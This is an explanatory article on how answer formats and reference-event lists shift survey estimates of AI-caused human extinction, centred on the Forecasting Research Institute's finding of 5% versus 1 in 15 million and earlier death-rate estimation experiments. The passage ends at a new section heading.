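# How answer formats shape small probability estimates of AI catastrophe

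## How a belief about a small risk becomes a survey answer

For more than a decade, researchers have asked AI scientists, skilled forecasters and members of the public how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. There are no past cases to consult, so these surveys collect personal judgements, and many of the answers are small numbers. Their size depends partly on the elicitation format, which is the way respondents must give their answers. They may have to type a percentage, complete the phrase "1 in ...", tick a range on a list or name a year. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100 in two different formats. The median answer was 5% in one and 1 in 15 million in the other, according to its research director Ezra Karger in an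 interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

Many of the best-known probability estimates for AI catastrophe come from two projects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They gave probabilities for threats to humanity and then spent four months arguing about them, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The AI Impacts survey, formally the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, polls researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences. The research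 group AI Impacts first ran it in 2016 and has repeated it since. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

### Probability as a degree of belief

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, that expresses how strongly a person expects an event. It differs from a frequency, which anyone with the right data can calculate. For example, Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, divides about 1,000 lightning victims a year by a US population of 280 million to get a yearly chance of 1 in 280,000. Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction by AI this way. Subjective probabilities are traditionally also interpreted as bets, so a person who puts an event at 10% should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. This interpretation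 doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the $100.

Some thinkers have doubted that such numbers mean anything. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015) cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held in 1937 that some matters offer no scientific basis for a calculable probability. The usual reply is that forecasters can be judged by their track records. If a forecaster says 10% on many different questions and about one in ten of those events happens, the numbers carry information even though no single one was right or wrong. But this reply is weakest for rare events. Karger notes that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. A researcher would need thousands of settled questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 0.1% is right or should have said 0.01%, since a thousand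 questions should yield only about one event even if 0.1% is right.

Eliciting a probability means getting a person to state it. The respondent reads the question, works out what event it describes, judges how likely that event is and converts the judgement into the permitted answer format. The researcher then combines many answers into one figure. Some respondents have a fairly definite number in mind before they answer, while others have only a sense that the event is "very unlikely" and produce a number because the survey requires one. Karger recalled, in paraphrase, a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and extinction and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. That is above the median answer to every extinction question in the AI Impacts survey. If a respondent has only a vague sense of the risk, a new format can change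 the judgement as well as the report of it, and there may be no exact prior belief for a better format to recover.

### The answer formats

Suppose a respondent believes an event has a one in a thousand chance. In the percent format, where respondents type or pick a number from 0 to 100, the correct answer is 0.1, if the box accepts decimals. In the 1-in-X format, the respondent enters 1,000 for X. People often call this the odds format, although odds are strictly the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, here 1 to 999.

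A list of response options can hide large differences between small probability estimates. One list in the AI Impacts survey begins with "very unlikely (<10%)" and "unlikely (10–40%)". A respondent who thinks the risk is 0.1% and one who thinks it is 9% both choose the lowest option, although the second estimate is ninety times the first.

Other questions ask people to divide 100 points, or 100%, among several outcomes. The AI Impacts survey does this with five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Our respondent would have to give 0.1 points to the worst outcome and divide the other 99.9 among the rest. Economic surveys use the same method. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) shows one participant's answer to a European Central Bank survey from early 2001. The participant put 15%, 50%, 30% and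 5% on four of nine ranges for that year's inflation and nothing on the other five. Readers can't tell from this format whether those zeros mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with".

Finally, survey questions can be about when an event will happen. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents see a probability and name the year by which the event becomes that likely. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the probability that the event will have happened by a given year. Both framings produce points on the same curve of probability over time, so a perfectly consistent person's answers would fit one curve under either framing. For small risks, the choice of fixed values also matters. The AI Impacts survey uses 10%, 50% and 90% in its questions about when AI will reach various milestones, and a person who thinks an event will never become as likely as 10% can't answer with an ordinary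 year.

### Converting one format into another

If p is the probability, then p = 1/X, and the odds are p/(1−p). The table applies these formulas to five probabilities. Its last column gives −log₁₀(p), the measure Ritchie proposed for explaining small risks to the public. It is the number of factors of ten by which p is below certainty.

| Percent | 1 in X | Odds | −log₁₀(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 (0.111) | 1.0 |
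| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 (0.0101) | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 (0.001001) | 3.0 |
| 0.00033% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 to 299,999 | 5.5 |
| 0.0000067% | 1 in 15 million | 1 to 14,999,999 | 7.2 |

On this scale, being struck by lightning in a given year is 5.4, and being dealt a royal flush in the next five cards is 5.8.

Odds and probability differ a great deal for likely events. At a probability of 50% the odds are 1, twice the probability, and at 90% they are 9. For unlikely events they are nearly equal, because the odds are the probability p multiplied by 1/(1−p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. The odds are 11% larger than the probability at 10%, 1% larger at 1% and 0.1% larger at 0.1%. A respondent who meant 5% but reported the odds as a probability would write 5.3%, so confusion over the word "odds" cannot turn 5% into 1 in 15 million. Something else that changes with the format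 must be the cause, such as the range of numbers that people consider or the examples printed next to the question.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which people generally saw a risk as smaller when they read it as a percentage ("5%") than when they read it as a frequency ("1 in 20"). Readers also have trouble comparing frequencies with different denominators, and some think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. These findings are about people who read probabilities and may not apply to people who have to produce one. The denominator mistake does carry over, though, because someone who wants to express a smaller risk in the 1-in-X format has to write a larger number.

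### Why answers near zero are fragile

A percent scale that takes only whole numbers has no options between 0 and 1%, where most of the table's entries fall. A person who believes the risk is 1 in 300,000 must write either 0, which means the event is impossible, or 1%, which is 3,000 times too high. Allowing decimals solves this in principle, but few people are used to writing 0.00033%, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that frequencies may work better than percentages for risks below 1%.

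AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods addresses the worry that respondents say 5% when they mean something minuscule. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels bound to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean. Her argument is good for people who start from a tiny number, but weaker for people who start from the words "very unlikely" and look for a percentage that sounds about right. Karger suspects that this is common, and that people who give a low figure often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

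Errors near zero are also lopsided. Someone who believes a risk is 0.1% can answer at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but up to 99.9 points too high. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that, because the scale has end points, random error tends to push the average answer towards 50%. Han and Budescu cite earlier studies in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided answers close to 0% or 100%.

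Suppose 100 people all believe the risk is 0.1%, but ten of them write 10% through a slip or a misreading. The mean answer is then (90 × 0.1% + 10 × 10%)/100 = 1.09%, almost eleven times what everyone in the group believes. Mistakes in the other direction can't cancel this out. If ten of the other ninety had written 0, the mean would fall only to 1.08%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1% in both cases. Baron and colleagues point out that the median avoids the effect and that the mean of the log odds arguably does too. In the first case, averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.16%.

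Reports on extinction risk usually lead with medians because a few very high answers can pull up the mean. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. A mean above the median doesn't prove error, since some researchers may sincerely hold very high estimates. The median also doesn't correct a mistake that most people share, such as one caused by an answer format that moves everyone in the same direction. If 51 of 100 respondents mistakenly wrote 10%, the median would be 10%. If a box that accepted only whole numbers led all of them to round up to 1%, the median would be 1%, and no method of averaging could recover their original beliefs.

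### Ratios and percentage points

Probabilities of 3% and 0.3% differ by 2.7 percentage points and by a factor of ten. To explain when each measure matters, Karger used roughly these figures, which were the tournament's median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 among AI experts and superforecasters respectively. An analyst who weighs costs against benefits multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected loss. With a world population of about 8 billion, 3% corresponds to 240 million expected deaths, 0.3% to 24 million, and 1 in 15 million to about 530. A programme that seems worth its cost if the expected deaths are 240 million may seem wasteful if they are 530. Going from 50% to 60% is a larger change in percentage points, but it raises the expected loss by only a fifth and will rarely reverse a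 decision.

Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level. If the limit is 5%, they would act on an estimate of 12% but not on one of 2%. The choice of measure can also determine whether two groups seem to have moved closer together. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, while the experts' figure went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger looked at the ratio and saw little convergence. The ratio is usually more informative for format effects on small probabilities, because a fall from 1% to 1 in 15 million is only about one percentage point.

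### Differences that do not come from the format

Apart from how people answer, two surveys can disagree because they define the catastrophe differently. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions for the tournament, after finding that earlier work used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The experts' median was 3% for AI killing everyone and 12% for AI killing at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2%.

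Estimates also depend on the period the question covers. In a later project of the institute, a group of AI sceptics put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. The same group gave 30% to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The two answers do not contradict each other, because both the period and the outcome had changed.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Grace and colleagues list the tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100: 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among nuclear and biological risk experts, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general. The highest is more than twelve times the lowest.

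To isolate the effect of a format, researchers therefore have to divide one pool of people at random, ask every group about the same event by the same date, and vary only the way of answering. Comparisons of published headline figures almost never meet that standard. The AI Impacts survey's usual median of 5% is about thirteen times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but its respondents were AI researchers, most of them answered a question with no deadline, and the outcome included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction.

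## The 2022 public survey: 5% in one format, 1 in 15 million in another

The public's two estimates of the risk of human extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute wanted to compare ordinary people with its experts and superforecasters. Karger's team recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 912 college graduates answered some of the tournament's questions. Most of them lived in the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up tournament results with the institute.

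In the first round, respondents gave percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters had said 1% and the experts 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the experts and superforecasters had taught the institute anything, since random people on the internet gave much the same numbers.

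The team then went back to the same people with a different method. Respondents first saw ten reference events, which are events of known probability that people can compare with the risk in question. The institute's report on the tournament quotes three of them:

- a fair coin landing on tails, 1 in 2
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life, 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becoming a US president, 1 in 10 million

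Respondents then estimated each risk in the 1-in-X format, and the medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as 1 in X, after the reference events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Estimates of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity also fell steeply.

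If the risk of extinction were the same every year from 2022 to 2100, the 5% answer would mean a risk of about 1 in 1,500 a year, and at that rate humanity could expect to last about 1,500 years. The 1 in 15 million answer would mean about 1 in 1.2 billion a year and an expected future of about 1.2 billion years. Constant risk from AI is an unrealistic assumption, used here only to illustrate scale. Few people can have held both views within one study, and it seems more likely that many respondents had no settled number in either round.

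The ratio between the two risk estimates changed far less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the first round and half of it in the second. This is weak evidence, because a ratio between two medians need not match the ratio that any individual had in mind. It is consistent with respondents having a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of how likely any of them is.

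The figure of 750,000 is also a ratio between medians, so it doesn't mean that the typical respondent's answer fell by that factor. Suppose that 45 of 100 people answer 1 in 15 million, ten answer 5% and the other 45 answer more than 5%. The median is 5%. If only the ten in the middle switch to 1 in 15 million, the median becomes 1 in 15 million, although the other 90 people gave the same answer both times. A median can jump like this when answers are widely spread, and the public's percentages for AI extinction were spread more widely than those of the experts or the superforecasters. A reader would need both answers from each person to know how many people changed their answers and by how much.

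### Two changes at once

Between the two rounds, the institute changed the answer format and also introduced the list of reference events, such as death by lightning, so the medians cannot show which change lowered the estimates. Everyone also gave percentages first, so some people may have taken the second request, with its examples of very rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high. Karger describes no comparison group that gave percentages twice or began with the 1-in-X format.

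Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One called the result "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias", the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. This commenter thought anchoring worked in both directions, because a request for a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99. A second commenter doubted that the format mattered so much. They thought a list with many tiny probabilities should be a stronger anchor than the switch from percentages to 1-in-X, and offered a small bet on the outcome of any follow-up study.

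The first commenter replied that estimates would probably still drop with hardly any examples, because people see the two formats in different contexts. They see "1 in a million" used for lotteries, where the chances are tiny, and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%, so a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, while the equivalent 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Someone who wants to convey "possible, but extremely unlikely" will therefore pick very different numbers in the two formats.

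This is a plausible account of the 2100 answers, but it does not fit the public's answers for 2030 well. In the same percent survey, the median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. At least half of the respondents therefore entered 0.001% or less, perhaps including some who entered 0, so the percent format did not confine them to numbers between 1 and 99 when the date was near. For 2050 their median was 1%, a thousand times higher. Their median for extinction through nuclear war was 1% for both 2030 and 2050, which looks much more like people settling on the smallest familiar percentage. The format may well have pushed answers up, but its effect seems to have depended on the question.

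To settle the matter, the second commenter proposed two new versions of the survey. One would show the rare events as percentages: 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the future president. The other would keep the 1-in-X format but list only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9), an American adult identifying as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (1 in 14) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). Together with the two rounds the institute ran, these versions would pair nearly every format with every kind of list.

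| | Rare events on the list | No rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in percent | proposed | first round, without any list: 5% |
| Answers as 1 in X | follow-up: 1 in 15 million | proposed |

The competing explanations predict different results in the two empty cells. If the format alone caused the drop, people who saw rare events as percentages would answer about 5%, and people who saw common events as odds would answer about 1 in 15 million. If the list alone caused it, the two results would be swapped. If each divided the answer by the same factor, that factor would be about 866 (the square root of 750,000), and both groups would answer about 1 in 17,000. The effect of one could also depend on the other. For instance, a list of rare events might have little effect when shown as percentages, because few people can see at a glance how 0.0003% differs from 0.00001%.

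A complete version would add a group that answers in percent after seeing the common events, because the first round had no list. It would also randomly assign people to groups instead of asking the same people twice, which would remove the fixed-order problem.

Even then, the experiment would not show whether the list makes answers more accurate. A list of rare events can pull answers towards its numbers simply because people have just read them, and it can also teach people how unlikely a 1 in 300,000 event is. Karger's team hoped for the second effect and chose the events because they thought comparisons might improve the forecasts. Both effects lower the answers, so a lower answer is no evidence of a better one. To tell the effects apart, Karger suggests asking about things with a known rate, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, where researchers can check which method brings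 people closer to the truth.

### Choosing the lowest number on the list

The institute later tried something close to half of the proposed experiment. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the obvious objection to the follow-up was that it had anchored people, since anyone who sees a set of low numbers will choose a low number. His team therefore surveyed the public sample again with a list that left out the rarest events. They found that several respondents were simply choosing the lowest number on the list.

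This is the best evidence that the reference events had an effect of their own, because the format stayed the same while the list changed. If the bottom of the list moves from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 300,000, a respondent who picks the bottom both times raises their stated risk of extinction by a factor of 33 without learning anything new about AI. But Karger did not say how many people "several" were or what the new median was. If they were a small minority, they could not have moved the median much. The variant also can't show the effect of the format, since nobody in it answered in percent.

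The medians from the first follow-up show something similar, though less directly. The rarest event that the institute's report quotes from the list is a newborn becoming president, at 1 in 10 million. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. If the list held nothing rarer, more than half of the respondents went below its last entry, so the median respondent did not just copy a number. But respondents could choose any X, including a billion or a trillion, and both medians were within a factor of three of this event. That would fit people who thought "less likely than the least likely thing here", wrote a somewhat larger X, and then chose a larger one again for AI because it is one of several possible causes of extinction.

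Karger suggested that the people who chose the lowest number may be badly miscalibrated, accepting as their estimate a number far from any reasonable one. Or they may only have meant that the risk is very low, and picked the last entry on the list as the easiest way to say so. He was not sure how anyone should update on their answers.

The second reading fits the variant better. The blank accepted any number, so a person who believed the risk was 1 in 10 million could have written that whether or not it appeared on the list. People whose answers change with the bottom of the list seem to be ranking the risk rather than estimating its size. But the first reading is still possible if the list shapes what people believe. A respondent with no prior view could look at ten events, conclude that extinction belongs with the rarest, and sincerely adopt the figure printed there.

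A follow-up question could help separate respondents who meant the number they gave from those who meant only "very low". *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, which Morris (2023) wrote with the institute, describes a method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge quantities such as loudness or weight. Respondents see a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and say only whether their estimate is higher or lower. Someone who has just answered 1 in 300,000 could be asked whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than a newborn becoming president. Someone who meant the number should say it is far more likely, but someone who meant "very low" might well say it is less likely, contradicting the first answer.

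Another test would be to ask people what action they want taken. Karger raised the possibility that beliefs about actions might not depend at all on how the probabilities are elicited. If respondents supported the same amount of spending on AI safety after answering 2% as after answering 1 in 30 million, their numbers would express little more than a general attitude. A sharp drop in support after the lower answer would mean that the elicitation method had changed opinions that matter for policy.

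People can also use a percentage as a label, and Lina Khan's 15% for extinction by AI may be an example. She offered the number as optimistic, though many people would find it alarming, and Karger took this as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. This is a single conversational remark, recalled from memory, and Khan may have meant 15% and called it optimistic because others had named higher figures. But if she meant only "low", her answer resembles that of a respondent who writes 1 in 10 million because it is the last entry on a list.

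If many people answer in this way, it is unclear which of their numbers a cautious government should act on. Morris describes an argument by some advocates of the precautionary principle, the view that serious dangers justify action before there is proof. They argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A commenter on the post replied that the errors probably run mostly in one direction. People almost never think about events as rare as 0.000001%, the commenter argued, so they are much more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, and a median would not reflect the few who err the other way.

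That reply assumes that respondents have a true belief but report it badly. The public survey gives some reason to doubt this, because the same people's answers changed so much with the format. Morris also points to older research in which people mostly ignored a very unlikely event until someone asked them to think about it, and then gave it too much weight. If that applies here, asking about extinction raises respondents' estimates before they reach the answer box.

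### Whether experts and superforecasters would move as far

The public's answers matter mainly for what they imply about other groups' estimates. Few policymakers would rely on what 912 college graduates think about AI, but many cite the medians of AI researchers, who also answered in percent. Karger thought the result should give pause to anyone who takes the tournament's 0.3% or 3% as correct, because people who had given roughly the same number cut it enormously after seeing a few comparisons.

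A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, gave two reasons to think that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect. Most of the experts had already formed a view on the question, so the method had less room to influence them. Superforecasters are more fluent in probability than educated members of the public and should be less easily misled by a change of format. The employee added that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that its size had surprised them all.

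The commenter who had blamed anchoring accepted both reasons but replied that they did not settle how much smaller the effect would be. A drop much smaller than the public's six orders of magnitude could still be large. The commenter imagined superforecasters' estimates falling by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The tournament's median estimates for extinction caused by AI would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters, and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for experts. Both groups would have moved less than the public, and the disagreement between them would have nearly disappeared. The commenter also asked whether the often-quoted 2% median among AI experts might, in a slightly different world, have been 1 in 50,000.

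These figures are invented, and some evidence suggests a smaller effect. Superforecasters could use tiny percentages when they thought them appropriate. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. When the same people answered 0.38% for 2100, they probably weren't just picking a number that sounded small.

The argument about experts is less reassuring than it seems. People who work on AI risk usually discuss it in percentages, so an expert with a settled view may already have a percentage in mind. Such an expert would probably give the same answer in every format by converting 5% into 1 in 20, but thinking in percentages could still have influenced the original 5%. AI researchers who have never put a number on the risk would be the most informative participants, but the tournament's experts included few of them if the institute's employee is right.

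In the September 2024 interview, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the method on superforecasters or domain experts but might do so. He also mentioned a large experiment on methods for eliciting low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov, which had a few hundred participants by then. A year earlier, Morris had announced a broader plan to find out whether top forecasters can make judgements about tiny probabilities that do not contradict one another, and whether those judgements are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known.

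The effect of question format came up again in November 2025, in a dispute over the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer repeated surveys about AI. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to a question that offered only three scenarios of AI progress, and cited the 750,000-fold difference as proof that the presentation of a question can matter enormously. Bouchard also argued more generally that nobody can detect such an effect by inspecting the answers to a single version. The public survey supports this, because its 5% estimate looked sensible and agreed with the experts before the institute tried another format.

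A co-author of the panel's report replied unofficially that Bouchard was conflating two problems. In the co-author's view, framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, whereas the 2022 result concerns how low probabilities are measured. The distinction is fair, since the event and date were the same in both rounds and only the answer format and the accompanying material changed. It also limits what the result implies for the panel's other questions, many of which concern events that are not especially unlikely. But the measurement problem still applies to extinction, where researchers are trying to measure low probabilities. A panel member who had earlier cited the panel's results against Bouchard conceded that the size of the effect cast some doubt even on well-designed surveys, but saw no better way to learn what experts think.

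The same author said that the panel would include tests of framing and of the "elicitation environment", with results to follow. The panel's ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026, asked about AI catastrophe directly. The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates as percentages and reports no comparison with the 1-in-X format. The median expert put the probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The institute drew attention to this fivefold difference, which may depend less on the answer format than the estimates themselves do. If experts gave answers a thousand times smaller when asked for 1 in X, the 10% would become 1 in 10,000, but the estimate for rapid progress would still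 be five times the estimate for slow progress.

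## Estimating known death rates: experiments with 1-in-X answers and comparison risks

Nobody can check whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is the better estimate of the risk of human extinction, but health agencies do count deaths from causes like botulism and lightning. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used such counts to measure how well people judge risks and how much their answers depend on how researchers ask.

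### Two starting figures for the same list of deaths

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, listed 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone there, to all diseases combined, which killed about 1.7 million people a year. In one experiment, 74 people who had answered a campus newspaper advertisement estimated the number of yearly deaths from each cause. The researchers first told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the official counts, and both groups used the same answer format.

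The people who started from 50,000 gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which the researchers suspected was due to anchoring. The table shows six of these causes. The averages are geometric means, which average the orders of magnitude so that a few enormous answers don't dominate (the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100).

| Cause of death | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate, starting from 50,000 | Average estimate, starting from 1,000 |
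|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

One starting figure was 50 times the other, but the average estimates differed much less, by a factor of 4.3 for botulism and 1.2 for heart disease. The widest gap, a factor of 5.4, was for poisoning by vitamins, which killed about one person a year. For causes that killed more than 10,000 people a year, the factor never exceeded 2.3. The starting figure therefore mattered most for the rarest causes. By comparison, the public's extinction estimates fell by a factor of almost six when the Forecasting Research Institute changed both the answer format and the accompanying examples.

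Both groups greatly overestimated deaths from the rarest causes and underestimated deaths from the most common ones. Botulism killed about two people a year in a population of 205 million, a risk of about 1 in 100 million. The two groups' average estimates correspond to 1 in 540,000 and 1 in 2.3 million. The starting figure also affected where people switched from overestimating to underestimating. The switch came at about 800 deaths a year for those who started from 50,000 and, less clearly, at about 250 for the others.

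People who know little about the causes of death on a list will produce this pattern if they guess cautiously, even if they have no special tendency to inflate small risks. Someone who has no idea how many people die of botulism or heart disease, and guesses a middling number for both, will be too high for botulism and too low for heart disease.

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people pairs of causes of death and asked which one killed more people and how many times more. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed citizens in town. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the league members 77%. Their ratios were much worse. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, and 96% of the students knew that stroke killed more. But the students' average ratio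 was 106 and the league members' was 468, although the answer sheet had a scale that rose in factors of ten from 1 to 1,000,000.

One possible reason is that people dislike writing large numbers, which would also affect answers in the 1-in-X format. The researchers tested this by asking other students how much more common one English word is than another, with true ratios as high as 6,126 to 1 for "the" and "cork". These students did not underestimate the large ratios, so they could write numbers in the thousands when they had a good sense of the quantities. The errors in estimating deaths therefore seem to have come at least partly from what people knew about them.

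The researchers traced many of the errors about particular causes to memory and news coverage. The students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, for example, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Telling participants about these suspected sources of error did not help them correct their estimates. Pachur (2024) revisits this explanation in *The perception of dramatic risks* and argues that the media are biased but people's minds are not. That dispute is about why people misjudge dramatic causes and does not affect the gap between the two groups with different starting figures.

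People do better when they don't have to produce a number. In Friedman (2014), 3,000 Americans compared 100 life-threatening risks in pairs, and the correlation between perceived and actual death tolls was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. These perceptions explained relatively little of what people wanted the government to do. Their views about which victims deserved protection and where the government should intervene mattered more. This gives some support to Karger's suggestion that people's preferences for action may not depend on how researchers elicit their probabilities.

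### Four ways to ask how deadly a disease is

The experiment with two starting figures kept the format constant. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, did the reverse and asked about the same quantity in four formats. The quantity was lethality, the share of people with a condition who die of it within a year. There were 20 conditions, including influenza, diabetes and injury in a car accident, and 158 people took part, about 40 for each format. Everyone first read how many people lived in the United States and how many died each year. The questions about influenza went roughly as follows:

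- Deaths per 100,000: of every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
- Total deaths: 80 million people had influenza last year. How many of them died of it?
- Survivors per death: for each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- Total survivors: 5,000 people die of influenza in a year. How many have it and survive?

An answer in any of these formats implies a death rate. In the survivors-per-death format, an answer of S is a risk of 1 in S + 1, so 999 survivors per death is a risk of 1 in 1,000. S is the inverse of the odds of dying, and for small risks it almost equals the X in the 1-in-X format. The table converts the average answers for five conditions into deaths per 100,000 people who have the condition.

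| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 | Total deaths | Survivors per death | Total survivors | Official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |
| Asthma | 155 | 12 | 14 | 599 | 33 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

The estimates for diabetes ranged from 15 times too low to 7 times too high. A researcher who used only one format could have concluded that people exaggerate the danger of diabetes or that they are complacent about it.

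The ranking of the conditions stayed largely the same across answer formats. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical, was at least 0.72 between any two formats and at least 0.82 between each format and the official statistics. Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that people had a core of beliefs about which conditions are deadlier, however the researchers asked. The two rounds of the public extinction survey gave weak evidence of something similar for AI and extinction as a whole.

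The most useful comparison for the 1-in-X format is between deaths per 100,000 and survivors per death, because neither question gave extra information about the condition. The survivors-per-death format produced lower average estimates for all 20 conditions, with differences ranging from about twofold for mumps to 200-fold for car accidents. Participants saw no list of rare events, so a format close to 1-in-X can lower estimates even without such a list.

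Lower estimates were more accurate only for the less deadly conditions. Across all conditions, individual answers in the survivors-per-death format were wrong by a factor of about 33 on average, compared with 10 to 13 in the other formats. But for the eleven conditions that killed fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who had them, the average estimates in survivors per death were typically wrong by a factor of 3.3, and those in deaths per 100,000 by a factor of 5.5. For the nine deadlier conditions, the factors were about 38 and 2. A format that lowers answers will look accurate when the true death rate is low and do badly when it is high.

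It is unclear why the formats differed. A reluctance to write large numbers could explain the high death rates implied by answers in the total-survivors format, where people wrote too few survivors, but not the survivors-per-death format, where people wrote numbers that were too large. The two formats that asked about survivors gave the highest and the lowest estimates, which counts against the idea that thinking about survivors makes a condition seem less deadly. Anchoring is hard to test here because each form contained several numbers that could have been the anchor.

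In a second experiment, almost 150 people made estimates for ten of the conditions, and the pattern was the same. This time the participants saw the correct answers after making their estimates, and about an hour later they were unexpectedly asked to recall them. The survivors-per-death group had made the worst estimates, but they recalled the answers about as accurately as everyone else. So people can use an unfamiliar format once they have learned some facts in it.

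The experiments don't show whether people have one belief about how deadly diabetes is and translate it badly into some formats, or know separate, loosely connected things about how many people have diabetes, how many die of it and how many live with it. In the second case, each question may draw on a different part of that knowledge. A better format could recover a single belief, but if people have several, there is no reason to treat the answer from any one format as their real opinion.

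### Adding a risk ladder

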